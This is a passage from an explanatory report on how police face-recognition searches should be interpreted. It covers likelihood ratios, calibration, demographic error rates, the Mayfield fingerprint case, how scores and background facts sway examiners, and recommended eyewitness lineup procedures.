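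The US National Research Council, which advises the government on science, recommended in 1996 multiplying the chance of a coincidental match by the number of profiles searched. A million comparisons give coincidence a million opportunities, so here the figure would go from one in 10 million to one in 10. (Its 1992 report had been more cautious still. It wanted laboratories to use some parts of the profile for the search and calculate the strength of the match only from other parts.)

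David Balding and Peter Donnelly, two statisticians, replied in 1996 that the adjustment was wrong in principle. The search found a man who matched and also cleared everyone else in the database. That makes the case against him slightly stronger than if police had tested him alone, because fewer other people could be the culprit. In their view, the likelihood ratio stays at 10 million.

The formula above shows how both approaches can lead to the same probability. In an idealized DNA search, the matching man has a ratio of 10 million and everybody else has zero. With *q* at 50%, the odds that he left the DNA are 10 to 1, a probability of about 91%. The Council's approach starts with the odds that the culprit is anywhere in the database, which were even before the search, and the adjusted evidence multiplies them by 10. Balding and Donnelly start with the odds that this particular man is the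 culprit rather than someone outside the database. Those odds were one to a million before the search, and the evidence multiplies them by 10 million.

Either figure can mislead when it is combined with the wrong prior. A juror who hears "one in 10 million" and starts from an even chance because the man is on trial will be far too sure of his guilt. One who hears "one in 10" and also remembers that the man began as one of a million has counted the size of the database twice and will be far too doubtful. Balding and Donnelly make the stronger case about how to weigh the evidence against one named person, but their number is safe only when it is presented with the small prior, and a candidate list usually shows no prior.

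Face searches are harder than this because comparing two faces doesn't give a clear match or non-match. Everyone in the gallery has a likelihood ratio above zero, and lookalikes have large ones.

### Turning scores into likelihood ratios

To find the likelihood ratio for a score, researchers run the algorithm on many pairs of photos, already knowing whether each pair shows the same person. For example, 500 of 10,000 same-person pairs (5%) might score between 0.60 and 0.62, compared with five of 10 million different-person pairs (one in 2 million). A score in that range is then 100,000 times as common among same-person pairs as among different-person pairs, so its likelihood ratio is 100,000.

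The ratio depends heavily on those five pairs. If chance had produced two such pairs, or ten, the ratio would have been 250,000 or 50,000. The ratio of 2 million in the earlier example is even harder to support with test data. At the same 5%, it would need a score that only one different-person pair in 40 million reaches, and a test with 10 million pairs would probably contain none. Researchers can build large test sets from relatively few people by pairing every person with every other. Edakoth and colleagues got almost nine million comparisons across four algorithms from 2,087 people. But pairs that share a person are not independent, so these comparisons provide less information than the same number of independent ones would.

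Where they have no data, analysts fit a smooth curve to the scores and read the likelihood ratio off it, so the ratio depends on which curve they choose. *Likelihood Ratio as Weight of Forensic Evidence* (2017) shows this with simulated fingerprints. Even after 100,000 comparisons between prints from different fingers, the ratio for a given score still differed between plausible sets of assumptions.

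A better method also accounts for how common a face is. Two similar photos of an unusual face are stronger evidence that they show the same person than two similar photos of an ordinary face, even if the similarity score is the same. Ribeiro, Neves and colleagues (2024) built this into a system for surveillance pictures in *Improving the evidential value of low-quality face images with aggregation*. Their statistical model scored each pair of embeddings for both similarity and typicality, and they used logistic regression, a standard way of fitting probabilities to data, to convert that score into a likelihood ratio.

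In one example, they compared a good reference photo of a man with 15 surveillance pictures of him, five each from distances of 1, 2.6 and 4.2 meters. Twelve of the 15 comparisons gave a ratio below 1, which wrongly indicated that the photos showed different people. When they averaged the five embeddings from each distance, the ratios correctly indicated the same man, at about 3 for 4.2 meters, 74 for 2.6 meters and 1,800 for 1 meter.

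A ratio of 1,800 would be useful if police already had a handful of suspects. In the gallery of a million, with *q* at 50%, it would give this man less than a 0.2% chance of being the person in the picture. A better algorithm might well produce a higher ratio. The surveillance set also had only 130 people, and Ribeiro and colleagues shrank their ratios to avoid overstating evidence from so little data. Still, the ratio of 2 million in the worked example is optimistic for a face on a surveillance camera.

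### Checking calibration

These numbers can be wrong, so testers have to compare them with known answers, for example by drawing a reliability diagram. They run many searches, including culprit-absent ones, in which they know who the person in the probe is. They group the results by stated probability, such as all the claims of about 60%, and plot how often the claims in each group were true against the stated probability. If the tool is calibrated, the points lie near the diagonal. A point below it means the tool was overconfident in that range. With 100 results in a group, chance alone can move a point by about ten percentage points, so the test has to be large.

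For likelihood ratios the usual summary is the log-likelihood-ratio cost. Ribeiro and colleagues give it as

$$C_{llr}=\frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{1}{N_{ss}}\sum_{i}\log_2\left(1+\frac{1}{LR_i}\right)+\frac{1}{N_{ds}}\sum_{j}\log_2\left(1+LR_j\right)\right],$$

where the first sum runs over the *N*ₛₛ same-person pairs in the test and the second over the *N*_ds different-person pairs. Lower is better. A system that always answers 1, and so says nothing, costs exactly 1. Confident errors are expensive. A ratio of 1,000 for two photos of the same person adds almost nothing to the first sum, but the same ratio for two different people adds about 10 to the second.

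The cost is higher when the system is poor at telling people apart, and also when its likelihood ratios are too large or too small. To separate the two faults, analysts recalibrate the test results as well as possible without changing their order. The resulting fall in the cost is the part due to miscalibration. *Feature-Based Likelihood Ratios for Forensic Science* (2026) reports this analysis for glass fragments. A typical run had a cost of 0.0225, of which 0.007 came from miscalibration. In the worst of 21 runs, moderate ratios were well calibrated, but very small and very large ones were not.

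That pattern is a problem for database searches, which depend on very large ratios. The standard cost is also calculated as if guilt and innocence were equally likely before the evidence, whereas a member of a million-person gallery starts with a one in two million chance of being guilty. A low cost therefore does not show that the tool is calibrated in the range that a search depends on. Testers should recompute the cost for other priors when they evaluate a suspect-ranking tool.

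These ideas are not new in biometrics. *The distribution of calibrated likelihood-ratios in speaker recognition* (2013) reports that NIST's 2012 test of voice recognition required systems to submit likelihood ratios instead of yes-or-no decisions. The *Interpol review of forensic image and video analysis, 2022-2025* describes a similar move in forensic face comparison, away from "it is a match". Police search products still mostly show a score.

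### Poor images

A table for interpreting match scores that was built from clear photos does not work for blurry ones. Blur pulls the scores of true matches down towards those of lookalikes, so the same score can mean something quite different. Ribeiro and colleagues tested single surveillance pictures using an error measure on which 0 is perfect and 1 means the scores give no information. The result was 0.043 at 1 meter, 0.143 at 2.6 meters and 0.545 at 4.2 meters.

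Poor images are known to make software miss people, but it is less clear whether they also produce more false matches. Grother warns that faces as small as 32 by 24 pixels can produce high scores between different people, and that turning the head away from the camera increases both misses and false matches. In *Accuracy and Fairness of Facial Recognition Technology in Low-Quality Police Images*, Cuellar, To and Mehrotra (2025) found nearly the opposite for false matches, which were most common when the images were close to their original quality. Misses rose as quality fell, most of all with blur and low resolution. They generated 50,000 artificial faces, sampled 167 as a gallery, and searched it for 167 others, about half of whom had a counterpart in the gallery. They varied contrast, brightness, motion blur, pose and resolution one at a time, and repeated the procedure 256 times with fresh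 samples.

Their explanation is that damage to an image destroys accidental resemblance as well as real resemblance. That is plausible for a fixed threshold, but the experiment used one open-source algorithm, and a gallery of 167 is far too small to contain many good lookalikes. Even in that experiment, low contrast and excessive brightness were exceptions that produced many false matches. Vendors therefore cannot assume that a poor image makes false matches less likely.

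Cuellar and colleagues also argue that face recognition is more accurate than many traditional forensic methods. They quote a false positive rate of 0.0001% for faces, from tests on good images, against 0.1% for fingerprint comparison. But the face rate, which is the one in a million from the gallery example above, applies to a single comparison, and a search makes millions of them. The fingerprint rate is for examiners judging one pair of prints at a time, so the two rates can't be used to judge which method is more likely to accuse an innocent person after a database search.

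One remedy is to measure how easily each probe, the picture from the crime, is confused with pictures of other people. Ruifrok, Vergeer and Rodrigues (2022), in *From facial images of different quality to score based LR*, compare the probe with low-quality pictures of people known to be someone else. If the probe scores high against these people, a high score against a suspect means less. The tool could then convert scores using data from images that are about as easily confused.

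### Uneven error rates

Even with perfect photos, algorithms confuse people in some groups more often than in others. NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, a regular test of these differences, compares good portraits of different people who share a sex, an age group and a region of birth, using the same threshold for everyone. The errors occur mostly because the faces really are similar by the algorithm's measure. One possible cause is that the training data contained too few people from a group.

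False match rates can differ greatly between demographic groups. In Grother's June 2026 slides, an algorithm from the vendor Innovatrics falsely matched about one in 24,000 pairs of men aged 20 to 35 from Eastern Europe and about one in 1,550 pairs from West Africa. Searches can magnify such gaps when the gallery contains many people from the affected group. In another of his examples, the threshold was meant to produce false alarms in one in 500 searches, but the rate for East Asian women was one in 16. These results are for particular algorithms, and others do much better. The experiment with artificial faces also found more errors for women and Black people, and the most for Black women.

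This can make a stated probability much too high. Suppose the earlier candidate with a 57% chance belongs to a group in which high scores between different people are 15 times as common as in the pairs the vendor used for calibration. His true likelihood ratio is then about 133,000 instead of 2 million. If the other candidates belong to the same group, their ratios shrink by the same factor. His probability falls to 11%, and the chance that the culprit is not in the gallery rises to 86%. The tool would still show 57%, and it could pass a calibration test on the whole population while overstating the case against almost everyone in that group.

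Vendors therefore need test pairs that resemble the case. *3D Face Reconstruction* (2023), a survey of forensic methods, says that turning a score into a likelihood ratio takes a substantial amount of data that matches the case in image quality and demographic group. Such data may not exist for a dim picture of a sixty-year-old woman from a small community, in which case the tool should report a wide range or no number.

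### Examiners' own estimates and the Mayfield error

When a tool provides no likelihood ratio, the examiner supplies one informally, in phrases such as "strong support". In *Do evaluative statements in facial identification overstate the strength of the evidence?*, Aggadi, Moreton and Busey (2026) compared such phrases with ratios calculated from tests in which many examiners had judged the same pairs of faces. Each ratio measured how much more likely a pattern of answers was for same-person pairs than for different-person pairs. For the pair with the strongest result in one test, 30 of 57 examiners chose "strong support" for the same person, and the calculated ratio was about 27. A European scale uses a similar phrase only for ratios of at least 10,000.

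Some of these tests used deliberately hard pairs, and the method pools the examiners' results, so a very good examiner may deserve more credit than these ratios suggest. But the gap is too large for these factors to explain fully. None of the ratios is close to what would be needed to identify a candidate from a large gallery as the culprit.

Fingerprint examiners once claimed certainty. After bombs on commuter trains killed 191 people in Madrid in March 2004, Spanish police found a print on a bag of detonators and sent an image of it to the FBI. The FBI searched its database of prints from tens of millions of people and got 20 candidates. Brandon Mayfield, the Oregon lawyer, ranked fourth. An FBI examiner identified the print as his, two colleagues agreed, and the FBI told a court that it was 100% certain. A court-appointed examiner later agreed.

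Spanish police had compared the prints in April and reported that they did not match. Agents had found no record of Mayfield traveling abroad in years. They arrested him anyway on May 6, as a material witness. Two weeks later the Spanish police matched the print to Ouhnane Daoud, an Algerian, and a judge released Mayfield.

The Justice Department's Inspector General reviewed the error in 2006 and found that the two men's prints were unusually similar. Searching tens of millions of people is a very efficient way to find such coincidences. Examiners had learned how similar different people's prints can be mostly from cases in which detectives brought them a suspect found by other means. An innocent suspect in those cases had no special reason to have a similar print. Because a search selects candidates for their similarity, the same number of agreeing details is weaker grounds for certainty.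 The Inspector General also found that the examiners had begun to see details in the blurred print that they had first noticed in Mayfield's.

A lineup is a more independent check on a fingerprint match than on a face match. In *When Facial Recognition Technology (FRT) Goes Wrong*, Fitzgerald (2026) sets photos of Mayfield and Daoud side by side and asks whether a person falsely matched by fingerprint would look like the real culprit. There is no reason he should, so if a witness had seen the man with the bag, a lineup would have been a fairly independent check on the fingerprint. After a false face match, the witness may pick the suspect because of the same resemblance that produced the match.

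### Who should set the prior

Tests can provide the likelihood ratios, but someone has to estimate *q*, the probability that the culprit is in the gallery, because it can't be determined from the probe image. In the table above, the first candidate's probability of being the culprit ranges from 17% to 77% depending on that estimate.

A detective knows things about a case that the vendor does not, such as that an airport thief could have come from anywhere, or that whoever broke into a staff-only storeroom probably had some connection to the place. But the detective also wants the case solved, and a higher *q* produces a more impressive result. If users can set *q* themselves, some will try 90% after getting a disappointing result at 50%, much as an agency can run a second search at a lower threshold.

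The vendor or the agency could estimate *q* from past cases. The best estimate would come from crimes that police solved without a face search, where they could check how often the culprit's photo had already been in the gallery. Even this estimate would be too high, because people with arrest records are also easier to catch by other means. It would also be the same for the airport and the storeroom.

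Forensic scientists usually prefer not to set a prior. They report the likelihood ratio and leave the rest to the court, which hears the other evidence. This makes sense at a trial, but it works badly for a detective looking at a search result at the start of a case, when there may be no other evidence. As Aggadi and colleagues point out, very small prior odds can outweigh even a large likelihood ratio. A detective who is shown only a likelihood ratio of 2 million is unlikely to divide it by the size of the gallery.

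The disagreement is only about *q*, which is uncertain, because the tool can always account for the exact size of the gallery, *N*. The tool can show the result for a low, a middle and a high value of *q*, which the agency chooses in advance. (A later section covers how to word this.) If the first candidate looks strong only at the high value, the detective can see that the lead depends on an assumption about the gallery.

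Facts about a particular candidate are better left out of the prior and added afterwards, each with its own likelihood ratio. Robert Dillon, for example, lived more than 300 miles from the scene. If a tool had lowered his prior for that reason without telling the investigator, the investigator might have noticed the distance and counted it again. The opposite mistake is more dangerous, because if a tool raises a man's prior for living near the crime and then returns his name, the detective may discover that he lives nearby and treat it as corroboration.

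## How scores, order and background facts sway the examiner

The examiner who reviews a candidate list is supposed to reject the lookalikes before a detective acts on one. An examiner's agreement with the software is strong evidence if examiners nearly always do this, but it adds much less than it seems to if they often accept lookalikes or agree because of what the software shows them. Most experiments on this have used untrained volunteers, and many of the people who review police searches also have little training.

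### How hard the comparison is

In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, White, Dunn and colleagues (2015) used commercial software to search more than a million Australian passport photos, then showed 36 students each probe photo with eight faces from the results. Half the lists included an older photo of the person in the probe, and the rest contained only lookalikes. The students saw no scores and the faces were in random order, so neither scores nor order could steer them towards a particular candidate. They still gave the wrong answer for 55% of the adult probes. The two photos of the same adult were almost ten years apart on average, which made the task harder.

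Those were clear passport photos. Merino and colleagues asked 100 untrained people to compare a sharp mugshot with one reduced in resolution. People were right 66% of the time with 30 pixels between the pupils, but only 51% of the time with 10 pixels, which is about what guessing would achieve. Their certainty, rated from 0 to 100%, fell only from 79% to 77%. An examiner who feels sure about a blurry still may therefore be no more accurate than someone guessing. An algorithm got 95% of the 10-pixel pairs right, so in that test the people would have been poor judges of the software's work.

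### What a label does to a judgement

Psychologists distinguish two reasons why someone might wrongly say that two faces match. Photos of the same person usually look more alike to an observer than photos of different people, but the two ranges of resemblance overlap. *Sensitivity* measures how far apart those ranges are for a particular observer, and so how well that person can tell matching pairs from others. The *criterion* is how alike two faces must seem before the person says "same". An examiner can accept far more lookalikes than an equally sensitive colleague because they require less resemblance.

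Researchers calculate both from two numbers. Let *H* be the share of same-person pairs that someone calls "same", and *F* the share of different-person pairs that they also call "same". Then

$$d'=z(H)-z(F),\qquad c=-\frac{z(H)+z(F)}{2},$$

where *d′* is the sensitivity, *c* is the criterion, and *z* converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve (50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1). A sensitivity of 0 means that the person is guessing. A positive criterion means a leaning towards "different", and a negative one a leaning towards "same".

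Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, used these measures to test how people judge faces after seeing someone else's answer. They showed volunteers 12 pairs of faces on paper. One group saw only the faces. The others also saw a label on each pair, "same person" or "different people", which they believed was the decision of a computer or another human. Each pair was labelled "same" for half of these volunteers and "different" for the rest, so the labels gave no information about whether the faces matched.

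| Label | Same-person pairs called "same" | Different-person pairs called "same" | Sensitivity | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 19% | 1.39 | 0.16 |
| "Same person" | 72% | 25% | 1.24 | 0.05 |
| "Different people" | 66% | 17% | 1.38 | 0.27 |

The differences in sensitivity were within the margin of error, but the criterion clearly shifted. With the "same" label, people could tell the faces apart about as well as before, but they needed less resemblance to call them a match. Around the middle of the seven-point scale, answers shifted by a full step, for example from "I am not sure" to "somewhat certain" that it was the same person. The average shift across all answers was about 0.4 of a step. The effect was the same whether the label supposedly came from a computer or a human, although more volunteers said they distrusted identifications made by people than by computers.

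In *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching*, Fysh and Bindemann (2018) had already found in three experiments that wrong labels made people less accurate. Howard and colleagues report that the two suspected that the labels drew attention away from the faces. If that were the main cause, sensitivity should have fallen.

Lowering the criterion can be reasonable. If an algorithm is usually right, its result is evidence, and someone making a final decision should use it. But an examiner's opinion normally goes to a detective who also knows the algorithm's result. If the examiner says "same" partly because of that result, and the detective treats the two as separate findings, the detective counts the algorithm's result twice.

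### Scores and criminal records

Police software often shows more than a label. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* (Stewart and Kukucka, 2025) tested two common additions, a similarity score and facts about the candidate's past. 149 American adults saw a surveillance picture of a robber and three candidates whom face recognition had supposedly found. The candidates were actually lookalikes, presumably innocent, whom the researchers had picked from the internet. Participants rated each candidate's similarity to the robber from 1 to 7, then chose one of them or "none of them". They did this once with scores beside the faces and once with background facts, both assigned at random.

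| Information beside the face | Average similarity rating | Share of picks |
|---|---|---|
| Score of 98 | 4.21 | 34.5% |
| Score of 90 | 3.58 | 31.8% |
| Score of 84 | 3.20 | 33.6% |
| Convicted of similar crimes | 3.53 | 51.2% |
| In prison when the crime happened | 3.22 | 26.2% |
| Served in the Coast Guard | 3.14 | 22.6% |

The shares leave out people who chose "none of them". No list included the culprit, so everyone who picked a candidate was wrong. In the task with scores, 74% of participants made this mistake, compared with 57% in the task with background facts.

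People rated a face as more like the robber's when it had a high score, but they were no more likely to pick it. A criminal record affected the ratings less than a high score did but affected people's choices much more. They picked the face paired with a criminal record about twice as often as a face paired with either of the other facts.

The experiment cannot establish that background facts sway people more than scores, because all the faces in the task with scores were of white men and all those in the task with background facts were of Black men. Most participants were white, and people find it harder to compare faces of another race. Stewart and Kukucka point out that harder judgements are also more open to bias, so race may explain the difference. The candidate with a score of 98 also always came first and the one with 84 always came last, so some of the scores' effect on the ratings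 may be due to position.

The participants also paid little attention. When they later judged six statements about the candidates as true or false, only 21 of the 149 made fewer than two mistakes. This may be why a quarter of the picks went to a man who was in prison at the time of the robbery. Some people may have noticed the word "incarcerated" but missed the date. A working examiner would presumably read more carefully. But the lookalikes in this experiment were not very close, and a search of millions of people would return closer ones, leaving more room for the other information to determine the choice.

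A detective may take a record of similar robberies into account, but if that record has already affected the examiner's answer, the detective will count it twice, just like the label. Removing the text from the screen may not prevent this. Michigan's gallery mixes driver's license photos with arrest photos, and an examiner may be able to tell from the picture alone which candidates have been arrested.

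### Position and length of the list

The best evidence on order comes from a study of professional fingerprint examiners. In *Impact of Human-Technology Cooperation and Distributed Cognition in Forensic Science*, Dror, Wertheim and colleagues (2012) gave 23 examiners 3,680 candidate lists, averaging 15 prints each, as part of their normal casework. The researchers had moved the matching print up or down the list. Its position affected how often examiners wrongly ruled it out or called it inconclusive. When examiners identified the wrong print, it was more likely to be one near the top, even when the right print was further down.

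*Quantified Assessment of AFIS Contextual Information* (Dror and Wertheim, 2011), a longer account of the research, reports no such effect from the scores of the matching prints. It notes that when a fingerprint search succeeds, the match is usually the first candidate. An examiner who has seen this hundreds of times will expect it again. That expectation saves time when the culprit is on the list, but when the culprit is not, the first candidate is only the most similar print from someone else.

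Rank does not explain every known error. Brandon Mayfield was fourth on the FBI's list, and Robert Williams was ninth on Detroit's. In both cases, the examiner chose an innocent man over higher-ranked candidates.

People also identify faces less accurately when the candidate list is longer, according to a 2018 study by Heyer, Semmler and Hendrickson that Stewart and Kukucka cite. One likely reason is that each extra lookalike is another chance to make a mistake. If an examiner wrongly accepts one lookalike in twenty, and judges each separately, there is a 34% chance that at least one of eight will seem to match. With 50 lookalikes the chance is 92%. The real increase would be smaller, because candidates further down the list tend to look less like the probe. But Detroit's examiner had two lists of 243 candidates each. If an agency shortens the list, though, it may remove the culprit.

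### A score or a bare verdict

Showing only "match" or "no match" might keep scores from distorting an examiner's impression, but Mueller, Hancock and colleagues (2024), in *Automated face recognition assists with low-prevalence face identity mismatches*, found that it was worse in one respect than showing the score. They asked Londoners to judge 160 pairs of faces, first alone and then with help from a real face recognition system. One group of 54 saw the system's similarity score, rescaled so that anything above 0.5 was a match, and another group of 56 saw only the words "match" or "mismatch".

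Scores and bare verdicts improved people's sensitivity by about the same amount. But the group that saw bare verdicts leaned further towards "match" and so accepted more of the pairs that showed different people. Participants who saw scores changed their ratings a lot when the score was far from 0.5 and only a little when it was close. Those who saw verdicts couldn't tell clear cases from borderline ones, so they changed their ratings equally for both and became overconfident about the borderline pairs.

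A tool that shows its answer should therefore show how strong the answer is. The experiment does not establish that an examiner should see the score before forming an opinion, because the system was right about every pair and nobody had a chance to catch an error. Nobody scored 100%, but anyone who always followed the system would have. A later section discusses when to reveal scores and whether to shuffle the list.

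The mix of pairs was also unlike that of a candidate list. Only one pair in ten showed different people, as at a passport desk where nearly everyone is honest, whereas nearly everyone on a candidate list is a lookalike. This matters because people adjust how readily they declare a match to how often they usually see one. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026) cites several experiments in which this happened when mismatches were rare. The research it reviews is mixed on whether people also become worse at the task overall.

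*Simulated AFRS as decision-aids in face matching* (Carragher and Hancock, 2022) did include errors by the software. With the software's help, people did better than they had alone but consistently worse than the software by itself. They often failed to correct its mistakes, even on pairs most people find easy, and overruled many of its correct decisions. Adding a human reviewer as a safeguard can therefore make the result less accurate.

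### Why better software leaves harder errors

In these experiments, people had trouble correcting the software partly because it influenced them. Edakoth and colleagues removed that influence by telling 801 untrained volunteers nothing about what any algorithm had decided. Each volunteer saw 12 pairs of clear, passport-style photos. Nine pairs showed different people whom a commercial algorithm had scored as alike, and three showed the same person.

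The researchers sorted the false matches by how strict a threshold they could pass. The easiest group would pass only a threshold that lets through between one in 1,000 and one in 10,000 comparisons of different people, and volunteers wrongly accepted 8.5% of these. The hardest group would pass a threshold of one in 100,000, and volunteers accepted 21% of them. Unlike Howard's labels, the closer lookalikes made people worse at telling the faces apart, with sensitivity falling from 1.81 to 1.24.

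An algorithm that makes few mistakes has already rejected the lookalikes that a person would easily reject, so its remaining false matches tend to be between people who really do resemble each other. Barragan, Howard and colleagues (2022), in *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions*, contrast this with cases where software fails to recognise the right person. A human reviewer can see the mask, injury or heavy makeup that can cause such a failure, but there may be nothing obvious to notice in a false match between two similar faces.

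The software and the reviewer make some different mistakes because they judge resemblance somewhat differently. A person may notice a scar or tattoo that an algorithm ignores. Mueller and colleagues found only a moderate correlation, about 0.5, between people's similarity ratings and the system's scores for photos of the same person. The correlation was lower for photos of different people, but the study had only 16 such pairs. These differences make human review still worth having, and the untrained volunteers caught about 80% of even the hardest false matches.

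The same results show roughly how strong a reviewer's agreement is as evidence. Volunteers said "same" to 67% of the true pairs and to 21% of the hardest false ones, a likelihood ratio of about 3. In the earlier example of a 10-million-person gallery, a "yes" from such a reviewer would raise the average listed candidate's chance of being the culprit from 4% to only about 11%. Edakoth and colleagues chose difficult true and false pairs, and a trained examiner would probably do better. But the candidates in the gallery example had passed a threshold of one in a million, so they would be even closer lookalikes than those in the test.

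These effects are not a reason to prefer a worse algorithm or a looser threshold. Suppose a stricter threshold cuts the number of false matches from 100 to 10, but the share of them that reviewers accept rises from 8.5% to 21%. The number that get past both the software and the reviewer still falls from about eight to two.

That benefit disappears when the tool always returns a fixed number of candidates and the culprit is not in the gallery. A better algorithm then returns just as many innocent people, and they may look more like the culprit. When the culprit is in the gallery, a better algorithm is more likely to put them on the list.

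Algorithms with similar accuracy may also differ in how hard their errors are for people to spot. The share of false matches that volunteers accepted varied almost twofold among the four algorithms in the test, and Edakoth and colleagues suggest that buyers should consider this. But the evidence for ranking particular products is weak. Each algorithm's result for the hardest group depended on three pairs of faces, so a couple of unusually similar people could account for much of the difference. The volunteers also judged one pair at a time, not a list, and saw better photos than police usually have.

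### Whether trained examiners do better

Defenders of human review can reply that volunteers are a poor substitute for forensic examiners, and the best examiners are clearly better. White and colleagues also tested seven specialists from the Australian passport office, who outscored untrained people by 20 percentage points on the same kind of candidate list. Route Fifty's *Combining the facial recognition decisions of humans and computers can prevent costly mistakes* (2018) describes a test in which professional groups averaged less than 10% errors and students more than 30%. *A Forensic Facial Examiner and Professional Team Advantage for Masked Face Matching* (Noyes, 2025) reports that 61 examiners and 39 professional teams also beat untrained people when one of the two faces was masked.

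The person who reviews a police search is often not a specialist. White and colleagues tested 24 passport officers who checked candidate lists in their daily work and had been in the job for an average of eight years. The officers did no better than untrained people. Practice alone may not help much because reviewers rarely find out whether they were right. Stewart and Kukucka cite a 2023 US government report that found only 5% of the FBI agents who used face recognition had completed formal training. Across seven federal agencies, untrained users had run nearly 60,000 searches.

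Short training courses may not solve the problem. *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions* (Curley, Breese and colleagues, 2025) cites a review of 12 studies in which the training such reviewers receive brought no overall improvement. Even specialists' accuracy depends on image quality. Merino and colleagues describe an experiment by Norell and colleagues in which 17 forensic experts judged 94% to 99% of the clearest images correctly, but only 45% to 54% of the worst.

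How far skill protects against suggestion is also uncertain. Curley and colleagues showed 195 people videos of someone walking down a corridor, then told them whether a person with exceptional face recognition ability had judged a second face to be a match. This influenced their answers, and participants with better face recognition were no less influenced than the others. However, only one participant was good enough to count as exceptional, and the task tested memory rather than side-by-side comparison.

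The studies of professionals are more worrying. The fingerprint examiners misled by the top of the list were doing their normal work. Stewart and Kukucka describe another experiment in which fingerprint examiners changed 17% of their own earlier judgements after hearing that the suspect had confessed or had an alibi. The only direct comparison of experts and novices they know of found that background information swayed experienced crime scene investigators as much as it swayed students, although the task was to assess a mock crime scene. However, face examiners tend to be more cautious than novices about declaring a match, which gives innocent candidates some protection. Nobody has measured how much a score or a criminal record sways trained face examiners when they review a candidate list.

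The most hopeful result comes from the test that Route Fifty describes. Combining one examiner's answers with the best algorithm's gave perfect accuracy, better than either alone, according to UNSW's version of the article. The test had only 20 pairs of faces, eight of them showing different people, so the combination could still make many errors on other faces. The examiner and the algorithm also judged the faces separately before the researchers combined their answers. But in a police search, the examiner sees only faces that the algorithm has already chosen, often with its scores beside them.

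## How a photo lineup can seem to confirm a false match

An examiner who agrees with the software has only compared the same two pictures again, while a witness who saw the culprit seems to offer new evidence. A lineup is therefore the natural next step after a face search, and the witness's choice looks like separate confirmation of the match.

### A test that a witness can fail

If an officer shows a witness a single photo and asks whether this is the culprit, a "yes" is hard to interpret. The witness may remember the face, or may trust the police to have found the right person. A lineup can expose a witness who is guessing, because most of the possible answers are wrong. In *Recommendations for Lineups and Photospreads*, Wells, Small and colleagues (1998) compared a lineup to an experiment. The police hypothesize that the suspect is the culprit, and the fillers make it possible for the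 evidence to contradict that hypothesis.

Witnesses often pick fillers, the people in a lineup who are known to be innocent. The Association for Psychological Science's *Injecting Science Into Police Lineups* gives combined results from 11 studies of real cases, covering 6,734 lineups. Witnesses picked the suspect in about 41% of them, a filler in 24% and nobody in 35%. More than a third of the witnesses who picked anyone therefore picked a filler.

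Filler picks can also be used to estimate roughly how often witnesses pick an innocent suspect, a mistake that police cannot see. Suppose the culprit is absent and the innocent suspect looks no more like the culprit than the five fillers do. A witness who picks someone anyway has a one in six chance of picking the suspect. *Eyewitness Lineup Identity (ELI) database* uses this reasoning to estimate the risk to an innocent suspect in a six-person lineup at 4.9%, a sixth of the share of witnesses who wrongly picked anyone. But the reasoning fails when the suspect looks more like the culprit than the fillers do, and a face search selects suspects for their resemblance to the culprit.

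### Nine recommendations and the errors they prevent

In 2020, Gary Wells and five other researchers updated the 1998 advice for the American Psychology-Law Society. There are now nine recommendations, and *On the Continuum of Foundational Validity* (Quigley-McBride and Blackall, 2025) reports that almost every eyewitness researcher agrees with them. Newswise (2020) summarizes the five new ones.

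The first is to interview the witness as soon as possible and record it on video. This preserves the description before a suspect's photo or a surveillance still can alter the witness's memory.

Police should then write down why they believe the suspect committed this particular crime, before holding the lineup. Researchers call this **evidence-based suspicion**, and it keeps police from putting innocent suspects in lineups. Every lineup with an innocent suspect carries some risk of a false identification, however well police run it, so a department that holds lineups on weak evidence will get more false identifications. *Suspect identification accuracy from lineups, in the lab and in the field* estimates that only 35% of the lineups in a set of Houston police data contained a guilty suspect. That figure comes from a statistical model, since nobody knows for certain who was guilty, and it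 is apparently the only such estimate for any real police force. How far to believe a witness depends on this share. *Estimating the proportion of guilty suspects and posterior probability of guilt* points out that where police almost never have the right suspect, even a confident identification deserves skepticism.

The advice is to put only one suspect in each lineup and choose fillers who do not make that suspect stand out. Otherwise a witness can pick out the suspect by elimination. The National Academies' *Reference Guide on Eyewitness Identification* (2025) gives the example of Uriah Courtney, whom a jury convicted of a sexual assault. The witnesses had described a man with a goatee. Only two of the five fillers had any facial hair, and Courtney's goatee was the most conspicuous. He served eight years of a life sentence before DNA evidence cleared him.

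Before the lineup, an officer should tell the witness that the culprit may not be in it and that they do not have to pick anyone. Without this instruction, a witness may assume that the police have caught the culprit and choose whoever looks most like the person they remember. After a false face match, that person is quite likely to be the suspect. Researchers used to advise officers to mention also that the culprit's appearance might have changed since the crime. Quigley-McBride and Blackall report that researchers dropped this advice after it led to more false identifications and no more correct ones. An officer might be tempted to give this instruction when a face search has returned an old photo.

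The procedure should also be **double-blind**, meaning that neither the witness nor the officer showing the photos knows which one is the suspect. Palo Alto University's *Foresight in Blind Line-up Procedures* summarizes a 2017 review by Margaret Bull Kovera and Andrew Evelo, who describe how an officer who knows might say "take your time" when the witness looks at the suspect, and "make sure you look at all the photos" when the witness looks at a filler. Such hints mainly lead witnesses who would have picked a filler to pick the suspect instead, which removes the errors that would have warned police that the witness's memory was poor. An officer who has just read "93% match" probably has strong expectations about the right answer. The size of the effect varies a lot between studies, and Kovera and Evelo call double-blind administration the least studied of the reforms.

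As soon as the witness decides, the officer should ask how confident they are and record the answer in the witness's own words, before later events can inflate that confidence. The victim in Courtney's case first said that his photo was "most similar" and that she was 60% confident, but at the trial she was sure. John Wixted and Gary Wells concluded that confidence is informative only when witnesses first make an identification, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Eyewitness Confidence Can Predict Accuracy of Identifications, Researchers Find*. Praise from an officer, or news that the suspect has been charged, can raise a witness's confidence without making them more accurate. The 2020 advice is to record confidence even when the witness picks nobody, which can help an innocent suspect.

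Police should also record the whole procedure on video so that others can check for hints to the witness. The recording also shows how long the witness took, which matters because *Comparing the strength of the confidence-accuracy versus response time-accuracy relationship* found that correct identifications were faster than false ones. Police should not show the same suspect to the same witness twice, because the witness may recognize the face from the first lineup rather than from the crime. *The effects of repeated lineups and delay on eyewitness identification* found that repetition made witnesses more likely to choose a suspect. The buyer who identified Jalil Richardson again at a hearing had already picked him from a lineup. Finally, police should avoid showups, in which a witness sees only one person, because there are no fillers to expose a guess.

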